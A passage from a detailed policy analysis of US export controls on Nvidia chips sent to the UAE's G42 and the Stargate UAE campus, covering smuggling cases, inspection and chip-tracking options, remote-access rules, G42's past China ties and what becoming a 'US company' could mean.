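| No Chinese equipment in the data centres | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, House Select Committee on China | G42's own policy, no published duty |
| US permission before chips change hands | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Adopted for transfers to unapproved recipients, if BIS kept the July system in November |
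| Limits on Emirati investment in Chinese AI and chips | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, House Select Committee on China | No published commitment |
| Matching investment in American data centres | House Select Committee on China | Adopted as a pledge |

Critics have had the most success with demands that BIS could meet through its general export rules. In a June 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar welcomed BIS's confirmation that Chinese companies outside China also need licences. Later that month, he and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, backed a bill to help cloud providers detect and report Chinese misuse (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). BIS's November rule addressed part of the same problem.

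Critics have had less success with their demands specific to the campus, for which they have to rely on G42's voluntary controls and whatever the two governments agreed in private.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

How much risk to accept in return for investment and influence is partly a matter of judgement. Much of the dispute, however, depends on five factual questions:

- **Diversion:** could chips, or computing time on them, reach China without Washington noticing?
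- **G42's reliability:** has the company really broken with its Chinese partners, and would it keep its safeguards if they became costly?
- **Host control:** could the Emirati state take over the machines or obtain model weights despite the American operators?
- **Physical safety:** can the UAE protect the campus from Iranian missiles and drones?
- **Enforcement:** would Washington punish a breach by a military partner that invests heavily in the United States and has business ties to the president's family?

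## Whether chips or computing time could reach China

If someone removed many chips from the campus, inspectors who could enter freely and read serial numbers would probably notice. A Chinese company that rented the same chips through a front company would be harder to catch, because the chips would stay on the campus. Until November 2026, much of this renting was legal even without a front company.

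### How smugglers have obtained chips

In the best-documented cases, smugglers lied about the buyer and moved the chips before anyone installed them. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of four people who had allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in property. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

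A larger case followed in December 2025. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That is about 5,300 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods, and workers in the wider network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

The case most relevant to the campus dates from March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to fool auditors checking on the real ones.

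None of these three cases is known to have gone through the UAE. The evidence of smuggling there is weaker. In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that chips were being smuggled to China in an organised way from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. BIS said in the July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities to stop "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's transport links.

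Nvidia long denied that its advanced chips were reaching China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them.

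Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment, Mollman reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

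### How far the campus resembles these cases

Missing chips would be easier to notice at the campus, where their intended location is known, than after a sale to a shell company, when the dealer may never learn where they went. The GB300 racks also need liquid cooling and a great deal of power, so a thief couldn't run them in an ordinary warehouse.

The warning signs the government tells exporters to look for fit the shell companies much better than G42. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists, for example, a customer with a residential address, a company with almost no online presence, an unknown installation site, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, none of which would apply to an order for the campus.

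Megaspeed is a closer comparison because it had real data centres that its supplier could visit. Its case, like the alleged use of dummy servers, suggests that knowing a data centre's location helps only if inspectors can see everything there. The same limit applies to G42, although it has more to lose than Megaspeed did.

The July 2026 rule may also have made it easier to use a false end user elsewhere in the UAE. Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders 20 servers and says they are for an Emirati ministry. Before July the exporter needed a licence, so BIS would have reviewed the order. Now the exporter needs no licence if the ministry is the recipient, so the system relies on the exporter to check the claim, which a careful one would do by calling the ministry. Apart from the Ministry of Defense, the list of approved entities doesn't name individual ministries, and BIS left G42's address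 blank.

Chips also leave data centres when they fail or are replaced. If 3% of G42's 35,000 authorised chips failed each year, about 1,050 would leave for repair or disposal, and the rest would leave when G42 replaced them. Some chips reported as failed might still work, and an older chip can be worth a lot to a buyer who cannot legally get a new one. Inspectors who checked only installed chips would miss these, so they would also need to check records of chips returned, destroyed or resold.

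### What an inspection would find

At 72 chips a rack, 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks. Suppose someone shipped five racks, holding 360 chips, to China and put convincing dummies in their place. Counting the racks would not reveal the swap. Inspectors would have to look inside them, which takes longer, so they might check only 50 racks chosen at random.

The chance that all five dummies fall outside the sample is:

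436/486 × 435/485 × 434/484 × 433/483 × 432/482 ≈ 0.58

The inspectors would therefore find at least one dummy about 42% of the time. Their chances depend heavily on how much is missing and how often they come:

| Racks missing | Inspection | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 random racks, once | 10% |
| 5 | 50 random racks, once | 42% |
| 5 | 50 random racks, four times, with a new sample each time | 89% |
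| 5 | about 220 random racks, once | 95% |
| 50 | 50 random racks, once | more than 99% |

A thief could instead take chips from many racks. Each GB300 rack holds 18 removable trays with four chips each, so taking one tray from each of 90 racks also yields 360 chips. All 486 racks would still be in place, so David Sacks's method of counting them would not reveal the theft. But inspectors who opened 50 random racks and checked every tray would almost certainly find one missing, because nearly a fifth of the racks would lack a tray.

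Checking every serial number would reveal the loss in all of these cases, as long as the operator cannot deceive the inspectors. The inspectors therefore need the list of serial numbers from Nvidia rather than from G42, and they should read the numbers electronically from the chips, since a label is easy to copy. They also have to prevent anyone from moving a checked rack into a room they have yet to visit. With several days' warning, an operator could borrow racks from another site to fill the gaps.

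A full count is feasible at this scale, though it would take more work for the 500,000 chips that Stargate UAE could eventually hold. Inspectors could combine a full electronic check with unannounced visits to a random sample of racks. No published text gives American officials the right to do either.

### What location reporting would add

Chips that report their own location could reveal whether any had been moved between inspections. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. It could confirm that a chip from the campus wasn't in China, but not that it wasn't in a warehouse in Dubai. A smuggler can't defeat the method by delaying the answer, because a delay only enlarges the area in which the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

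Nvidia already sells a partial solution called Fleet Intelligence. The tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect smuggling. But customers choose whether to use the location monitoring, and a smuggler would leave it off. The tool is more useful for a customer that wants to prove its honesty. If G42 turned it on for every chip and gave BIS the results, it would need to explain any chip that stopped reporting.

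Congress may require some form of verification. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, the day the two presidents unveiled the campus, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

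The doubts about feasibility look overstated. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures, but put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia describing software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". Both favor the bill, but their accounts fit the product Nvidia has since released.

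The bill may not require much at the campus. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including a location signal from the chip and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced. The inspection example supports that objection, since an operator who knows the date can fill the gaps before anyone arrives.

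The bill would also give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exports. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement could start as late as the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate for completing Stargate UAE is January 2028, so most of its chips could arrive before the requirement took effect.

The bill is nevertheless closer to passing than ever. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that members of Congress proposed in July 2026 to add three export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. The three appear to be the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott,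 the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. The final text had not been published by 4 December.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, to China for at least 18 months. It would not stop deliveries to Abu Dhabi, but it would leave Chinese buyers without a legal alternative and so keep the reward for smuggling high. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. That would help more than a location report, because a stolen chip might then be useless to its buyer.

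### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

American export law covers shipments out of the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country to a new user or use. A cloud customer sends data to a chip and gets results back, but the provider keeps the chip, so BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A Chinese company may therefore be able to use a GB300 server through a cloud service even if it cannot legally buy one.

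The amount of computing power involved can be large. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days:

1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million chip-hours

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count the older GB200 as equal to 2.5 H100s. If a GB300 does at least as much work, the rental would equal at least 5.4 million H100-hours, nearly twice DeepSeek's figure. Training the leading models of late 2026 takes far more, but this much computing would still be valuable to a company short of good chips.

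At 2 kW each, the 1,000 rented chips would use 2 MW, or 1% of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. Neither an inspection nor a location check would reveal anything wrong.

At the hearing on 3 December, Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not name the UAE. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in November that he had warned the administration from the start about smuggling and remote access.

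### What BIS tells companies about Chinese customers

BIS addressed part of the problem on 13 May 2025, two days before the campus announcement, with its control on training AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The policy statement (BIS 2025) covers anyone who ships chips to a cloud provider for this purpose, anyone who transfers chips already abroad, and any "U.S. person" who supports the training.

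The last category matters most for Stargate UAE. If OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster, they and their American staff could break the law by providing a service, even without transferring any chips. Core42 is an Emirati company, so when it rents out chips in its own cloud, this part of the statement applies only to Americans who help it do so.

The statement applies only if the provider knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It would not cover a Chinese retailer that trained a shopping assistant in Abu Dhabi. Nor would it cover a Chinese laboratory that trained a general model, unless the provider knew of such a use. But BIS forbids companies to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out. It can also blacklist a foreign company for training models for these military or weapons uses, even if the company has broken no rule, which gives G42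 a reason for caution.

BIS published its guidance on diversion the same day. It treats a cloud provider as suspect if the provider cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. It advises suppliers to get written assurances from data centres and to visit the sites or use independent auditors. It also advises extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 MW or more, since they could supply enough chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 20 times that size. But these are recommendations to exporters such as Nvidia, and the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the guidance documents are not official rules.

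BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply the chips to Chinese companies' offices abroad. It is firmer but deals only with possession of the chips. A question-and-answer list in June added that the requirement includes servers containing them. BIS would normally refuse such a licence because a January 2026 rule kept a "presumption of denial" for these companies (Federal Register, 2026).

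The May 2026 guidance also lets "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise follow the rules keep using and servicing chips already in place until BIS decides otherwise. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The guidance does not mention rental, so a Chinese company's Dubai office that could not buy a server could still rent one from a cloud provider.

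BIS's November 2026 rule narrowed that gap for large rentals. It applies a licence requirement to the chips and the data centre that holds them, so BIS did not have to redefine renting as exporting. The table shows how the rules apply to four cases in the UAE.

| Case | Before November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary buys GB300 servers | Licence needed, normally refused | The same |
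| The subsidiary rents a large number of chips from Core42 | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed for the chips in the data centre |
| The subsidiary rents a few chips | Usually no licence needed | Probably still none |
| A Singaporean company rents chips and secretly works for a Chinese one | Licence needed if the provider knows of a military intelligence or weapons use | Depends on whether anyone discovers the real customer |

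### How customer screening could catch or miss a front company

Suppose a company in Singapore asks Core42 for the use of 1,000 chips for 90 days, saying it wants to train a translation model. A Chinese laboratory is actually paying the bills and will receive the finished model.

Screening could catch the company at several points. The company register might show a Chinese parent. BIS advises exporters to check when a customer was founded, who owns it and whether the order fits its line of business, so a six-month-old company with three employees and an order for 1,000 chips should stand out. Core42 could ask where the money comes from and refuse the customer if it will not name its ultimate owner. Once the work begins, logins from China or the sudden transfer of a very large file could prompt further questions. G42's real-time monitoring might also flag a training run of this size.

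An established front company could avoid most of this. The laboratory could use a Singaporean firm with local owners, several years of accounts and a real translation business. The firm would pay from its own bank account and connect from its own office. It would be headquartered in Singapore by any ordinary test, and only its private contract with the laboratory would reveal the Chinese customer. Core42 has no right to see that contract unless its terms of service provide for it. The firm's usage would also look normal, because training a translation model for a Chinese client produces the same pattern as training one for a Singaporean client.

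The laboratory can also try again after a refusal. If each provider's screening caught 90% of such fronts, ten independent attempts through different companies and providers would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. Providers could lower that chance by sharing the names of customers they had refused. A refused cloud customer loses only some time, whereas a smuggler can lose the chips in a failed attempt.

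G42's planned monitoring system would record customer accounts rather than the people behind them, so the better safeguard is to check large customers much more closely than small ones. A rental of 1,000 chips is big enough to justify visiting the customer's office, examining its finances and requiring it by contract to disclose whom it works for.

### Bills to control remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the rental of computing time. According to eeNews Europe, it would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location than the hardware. Baker McKenzie says the controls would apply only where the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

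The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Mike Lawler, argued that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Lawler (2026), in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*). The Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version. In February the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Senate leaders to give the bill priority (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026).

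The bill then went to Scott's Banking Committee, and there is no public sign that the Senate has passed it. It also does not seem to be among the three measures Scott agreed to attach to the defence act. Congress may therefore make chips easier to locate while leaving BIS's own rules to govern remote access.

BIS's November rule makes the bill less urgent but doesn't replace it. In June, FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. BIS has since found a way to control much of that access by regulating the chips. A company accused of breaking the rule could still argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers, and a later administration could withdraw the rule without asking Congress. A law would be harder to challenge or reverse. It would also let BIS act directly against the customer, whereas the November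 rule works mainly through the supplier and the data centre.

The new law would make the secret arrangement with the Chinese laboratory illegal, which would put the firm in Singapore at greater legal risk and give investigators firmer grounds for a case. But it would not identify a well-hidden front company, so the provider would still have to find out who the real customer was.

### What is known about misuse, and what would settle the question

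No known public finding shows that chips supplied under the partnership have reached China or that a Chinese company has misused them remotely. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery only in May 2026, so there have been few chips to steal and little time to discover a theft. The US investigation of Megaspeed was under way in 2024, but Nvidia's chief executive first spoke publicly about his company's concerns in December 2026. With a similar delay, a breach in Abu Dhabi in the summer of 2026 would not become public until well into 2028.

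Physical diversion is the easier question to settle. Nvidia knows which chips it shipped to the UAE. If inspectors independent of G42 arrived unannounced, obtained a signed electronic reply from every chip present, and confirmed that each missing one was under repair, lawfully sold or destroyed, they could say with confidence that no significant number had gone to China. They would have to repeat the inspection as new chips arrived. A single GB300 found in China with a serial number from a shipment to the UAE would prove that diversion had occurred, though not how much.

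To check remote access, an auditor would need a list of every customer above a certain size, with its real owners and the clients it works for. The auditor would also have to compare recorded use with the electricity bill to check that no customer was missing from the list. A clean result would still be less certain than a count of chips, because a well-run front company has convincing papers. The strongest evidence that the controls had failed would probably come from China, for example from a laboratory's payment records or an employee who could say where the laboratory had trained its model.

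## G42's record with China and the condition that it become a US company

G42 screens the customers of Core42's cloud, and an auditor looking for a hidden Chinese customer would have to start from its records, so G42's help would make the search much easier. But in 2023 G42 was still using servers from Huawei, which the US government had blacklisted, and American intelligence agencies were reportedly looking into its ties with China. By July 2026 BIS trusted G42 enough to let it import advanced chips without a licence, but only for nine months. To keep that status, G42 must become a "U.S. company" or apply again.

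### Who owns and runs G42

G42 was founded in 2018, according to DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026). Its shareholders include the ruling family, Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft. The Decoder, summarising a 2023 New York Times investigation, says G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls the company. The size of each shareholder's stake is less clear.

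Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) also lists sovereign wealth and strategic ties with the United States among his responsibilities. His promises on G42's behalf therefore carry nearly as much weight as promises from the Emirati state. But he would also be one of the officials best placed to investigate if G42 broke them.

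Ithildin, an unofficial online dossier, lists seven G42 directors. Two come from American investors: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Egon Durban, the co-chief executive of Silver Lake. The other five are G42's chief executive, its general counsel, the head of Mubadala, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department, and Sheikh Tahnoon. If the list is right, American investors would need two more of the seven seats for a majority.

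The chief executive, Peng Xiao, has attracted as much American suspicion as the chairman. In *American National Security for Sale*, Senate Banking Democrats say that he renounced his US citizenship. Citing The New York Times, they add that he used to run a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool. According to The Washington Times (2024), Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, said that Xiao had held leadership positions at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter.

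### What G42 did with Chinese companies

G42's relationship with Huawei is the best established of its Chinese ties because G42 itself acknowledged it. Huawei had supplied servers and other data centre equipment, and in December 2023 Xiao said G42 would phase out these purchases, according to Fortune (2023).

About a week earlier, The New York Times had reported more serious concerns, citing unnamed officials. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the story, Biden's officials were pressing G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in person. American officials feared that G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

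In January 2024, Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. He alleged that G42 did extensive business with Chinese military companies, state-owned companies and intelligence services, according to the committee's summary of his letter, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). He also named BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reported in *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) that G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its "military industrial complex".

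The letter is official, but the accusation in it comes from one committee chairman. There is no public sign that BIS acted on it, and two and a half years later BIS put G42 on a list of approved buyers instead.

The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to Middle East Eye's summary. The think tank FDD (2025) identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, which reportedly outrange some American missiles.

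Accounts of what G42 supplied differ. FDD mentions components for targeting and flight systems, Middle East Eye refers to G42's own technology, and the Senate Democrats call it "U.S. technology". The transfer may have broken US export law if the technology was American, but probably did not if G42 had developed it independently. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times report, which cited anonymous sources.

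Two administrations kept dealing with G42 after the alleged discovery. Biden's White House supported Microsoft's investment in 2024, and Trump's Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 less than a month after the Financial Times story. Senior officials presumably knew of the intelligence, but they may have thought it weak or out of date, or cared more about drawing G42 away from Huawei.

### What G42 removed and sold

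Xiao explained the break with Chinese suppliers as a choice between two countries, telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides". In February 2024 he told Bloomberg that G42 had already sold all its investments in China and no longer needed a physical presence there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. Gallagher welcomed the sale.

Some of those investments seem to have stayed in Abu Dhabi. The Senate Democrats cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, an investment firm there, had taken on G42's China fund. They see this as an attempt to obscure G42's links with Beijing, but it could also have been an ordinary sale to a local buyer. Either way, Xiao's statement could be accurate about G42 and still do little to reassure Washington about Abu Dhabi's wider interests in China.

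G42 has also dated the break too early. It said it had followed a strategy "since 2022" of aligning with American partners and not engaging with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with Xiao's promise in December 2023 to phase out Huawei purchases. According to DW, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, found that the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023, but G42 was still announcing its withdrawal in early 2024.

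The claim that G42 removed Huawei has better support. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said publicly in June 2024 that Microsoft's deal with G42 had pushed Huawei out. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42's China ties had been severed.

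Other American officials remained wary of G42. In July 2024 John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for a classified briefing because they were still concerned about the safeguards, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The select committee also accused Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba of "personally intervening" to stop it from meeting G42's representatives, according to the Wikipedia article *G42 (company)*. In July 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that some Trump officials wanted to deny G42 direct access to chips.

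The following table grades the main claims by their best public source.

| Claim | Best public source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipped G42's data centres | Company statement by Xiao | Strong, because G42 had no reason to invent it |
| G42 worked with Chinese military companies and intelligence services | Official document (Gallagher's letter) | An allegation that G42 denies |
| The CIA wrote a report on Xiao | Anonymous officials in The New York Times | Plausible, but its contents are unknown |
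| G42's technology improved Chinese missiles | Anonymous sources in the Financial Times | Serious but unproven |
| G42 replaced Huawei | Named official (Chhabra) and company statements | Fairly strong |
| G42 sold its Chinese investments | Company statement by Xiao | Probably true of G42, but another Abu Dhabi firm reportedly took on the fund |
| G42 has no remaining China ties | Named official (Helberg) | Moderate, since he spoke only to the best of his knowledge |

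The evidence suggests that G42 had close commercial ties with China and, under heavy American pressure, gave up most or all of them to get better technology. That is some reason to trust G42, since the incentive still exists, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would act if American chips became less valuable to it.

### The April 2027 deadline

The July 2026 rule contains two statements about G42's future that do not quite match. In the explanatory part, published in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". This implies that they would not need to apply if they became US companies by then.

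The list of approved entities does not mention that condition. A note to the list provides that the approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Steptoe, a law firm, also describes the expiry as automatic. Since the list is part of the regulations and the explanation is not, G42 would be unwise to rely on becoming a US company alone, and would also want BIS to issue a notice before the deadline.

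The note also lets BIS extend the approval without any change of ownership, so G42 can stay Emirati and hope for an extension. It can also apply for a new approval. Since an answer can take 35 days, G42 would have to apply by 2 March to be sure of an answer by 6 April.

The date is 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS did not explain why it chose that period.

If the approval lapsed, G42 would need licences for new shipments, but the rule would not require it to return chips it already had. The deadline gives G42 a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April, and gives BIS an occasion to examine the company's behaviour.

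### What "US company" could mean

BIS did not define the term. It could refer to where G42 is incorporated, where it has its headquarters, who owns most of its shares, or who controls its board.

Incorporation would be the easiest to arrange. G42 could set up a holding company in Delaware and put its existing businesses under it. The export regulations treat a company organised under American law, including its foreign branches, as a "U.S. person", so the holding company would have to obey the restrictions on Americans who help train models for Chinese military intelligence. But a separately incorporated Emirati subsidiary is not a branch, so if Core42 remained one and kept the chips, the same people in Abu Dhabi could run them much as before.

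An American headquarters would matter more if senior managers and records moved with it. US investigators could then question the managers and demand the records without the UAE's help. G42 would also resemble the eight companies on the list that BIS calls "U.S.-headquartered", whose approval has no expiry date and extends to their subsidiaries. An office alone would not make much difference. Core42 has already taken 20 MW of data centre capacity in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), and BIS evidently did not think its American business made it a US company.

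Majority ownership is the meaning that best fits the reporting. Just Security cites reports of an Emirati promise to turn G42 into an American company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". But owning most of the shares does not guarantee control. Suppose American investors bought 51% of G42 while the Emirati owners kept 49% in a special class with ten votes a share:

- American votes: 51 × 1 = 51
- Emirati votes: 49 × 10 = 490
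- Emirati share of the vote: 490 ÷ 541 ≈ 91%

Even if Americans owned most of G42, the Emirati shareholders could choose every director if their shares carried enough extra votes. With equal votes, a dozen American funds with small stakes might still let Sheikh Tahnoon run the company.

Control of the board would change the most. American investors with four of seven seats could replace the chief executive, order an outside audit, or bar Core42 from accepting a suspicious customer. But the directors would still owe their duties to G42 rather than to BIS, and a profitable customer might tempt them as much as it would tempt an Emirati board.

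BIS could adapt the stricter test it already uses for Chinese companies, which considers where both a business and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Under a similar test, a Delaware company with its parent in Abu Dhabi would still be Emirati. For G42, a useful definition of a US company would also cover who can dismiss the chief executive and who decides which customers may use the chips.

### Talks about selling G42

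In July 2026, within days of the rule, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

In early September, Bloomberg also reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, it reported that the company was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips. *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (Valecha, 2026) describes both sets of talks as early-stage. TNW writes that another option was a new vehicle established in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and G42 told the agency that it did not comment on confidential discussions.

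TNW, following Bloomberg, writes that G42 needs to change its corporate structure to keep buying chips without a licence. Under the rule, however, G42 could get an extension or a new approval with its current structure. TNW adds its own argument that American ownership is "the only structure that does not need renewing". G42 probably hopes this is true, but the rule's note on automatic expiry has no exception for a company that changes ownership.

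Creating a new US company might suit Abu Dhabi better than selling the whole group. According to Ithildin, G42's other businesses include M42, a healthcare company, and Presight, which analyses data. The Emirati government may not want American shareholders to control such sensitive businesses. G42 could move only its chips and cloud contracts into the new company and sell a majority stake in it. But the new company would not be on the list of approved entities, so it would need its own approval unless it counted as a subsidiary of an approved American company.

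A sale also has a financial motive. Vijay Valecha, chief investment officer of the Dubai brokerage Century Financial, argues that outside capital would let Gulf states build more without proportionally increasing their own exposure. But an American buyer would also take on G42's political history. The chipmaker Cerebras, whose biggest customer is G42, had to delay its stock market listing because of those ties, according to a Reuters report cited by Semafor (2025). A US government committee cleared G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025, but by that December G42 was no longer listed as an investor.

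No sale had been announced by early December 2026, four months before the 6 April deadline. A majority sale of a company this politically sensitive would normally take longer, so an extension or a new application looks more likely than a sale completed on time.

### Would American ownership protect the chips?

Just Security, which criticizes the July rule, accepts that American ownership would give the US government greater oversight of G42. If Core42 rented chips to a front for a Chinese laboratory, investigators could demand the contract from its American parent. They could prosecute managers in the United States who had knowingly broken the law, and the parent could order Core42 to close the account. At present, BIS's main threat against an Emirati company is to cut off future supplies.

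Sceptics can reply that the machines would stay in Abu Dhabi and that mostly the same employees would run them. The ruling family would probably keep a large stake, and Sheikh Tahnoon would still be national security adviser even if he gave up the chairmanship. TNW points out that G42 already has American investors, and that this has not settled the question of its access to chips.

American ownership would help most against careless or dishonest managers, provided the new owners could replace them and see the customer records. It would help much less if the Emirati state ordered employees to grant physical access or hand over data, because those employees would still be subject to Emirati law.

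A purely formal change could make matters worse. If BIS accepted a Delaware address or a majority of non-voting shares and then gave G42 the same open-ended approval as Microsoft, Washington could no longer use the April deadline to demand security conditions. It would make more sense for BIS to define "U.S. company" by who controls G42, and to require the monitoring and customer checks regardless of who owns it.

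## What the Emirati state could do with a campus on its soil

Even if American investors bought most of G42, its data centres would stand on Emirati land, run on Emirati electricity and employ people who have to obey Emirati law. The state could quietly ask for a customer's files or openly send in soldiers. There is no known public evidence that it has done either to an American data centre, or plans to. But the campus is meant to run for decades, and alliances can change in that time.

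### Who controls each part of the site

Chavez describes sovereignty over such projects as layered, because one party may own the buildings while another runs the cloud software and a third controls access to the AI models. The table applies this idea to Stargate UAE. Several entries are inferences from company statements and press reports, since the contracts are secret.

| Layer | Who seems to hold it | What is undisclosed |
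|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | The Emirati state and G42, through Khazna | Who may enter, and whether any area is closed to Emirati staff |
| Electricity and cooling | Emirati utilities and Khazna | Who can order a cut, and how long the backup lasts |
| Chips | G42, reportedly | What happens to them if OpenAI leaves |
| Network | Cisco supplies the equipment | Who administers it and controls the cables leaving the site |
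| Operating software | OpenAI and Oracle | Whether G42 staff have administrator access |
| Customer data | OpenAI for its own users, other cloud providers for theirs | Where it is stored and who has the encryption keys |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Which models will be there, and whether copies stay on site |

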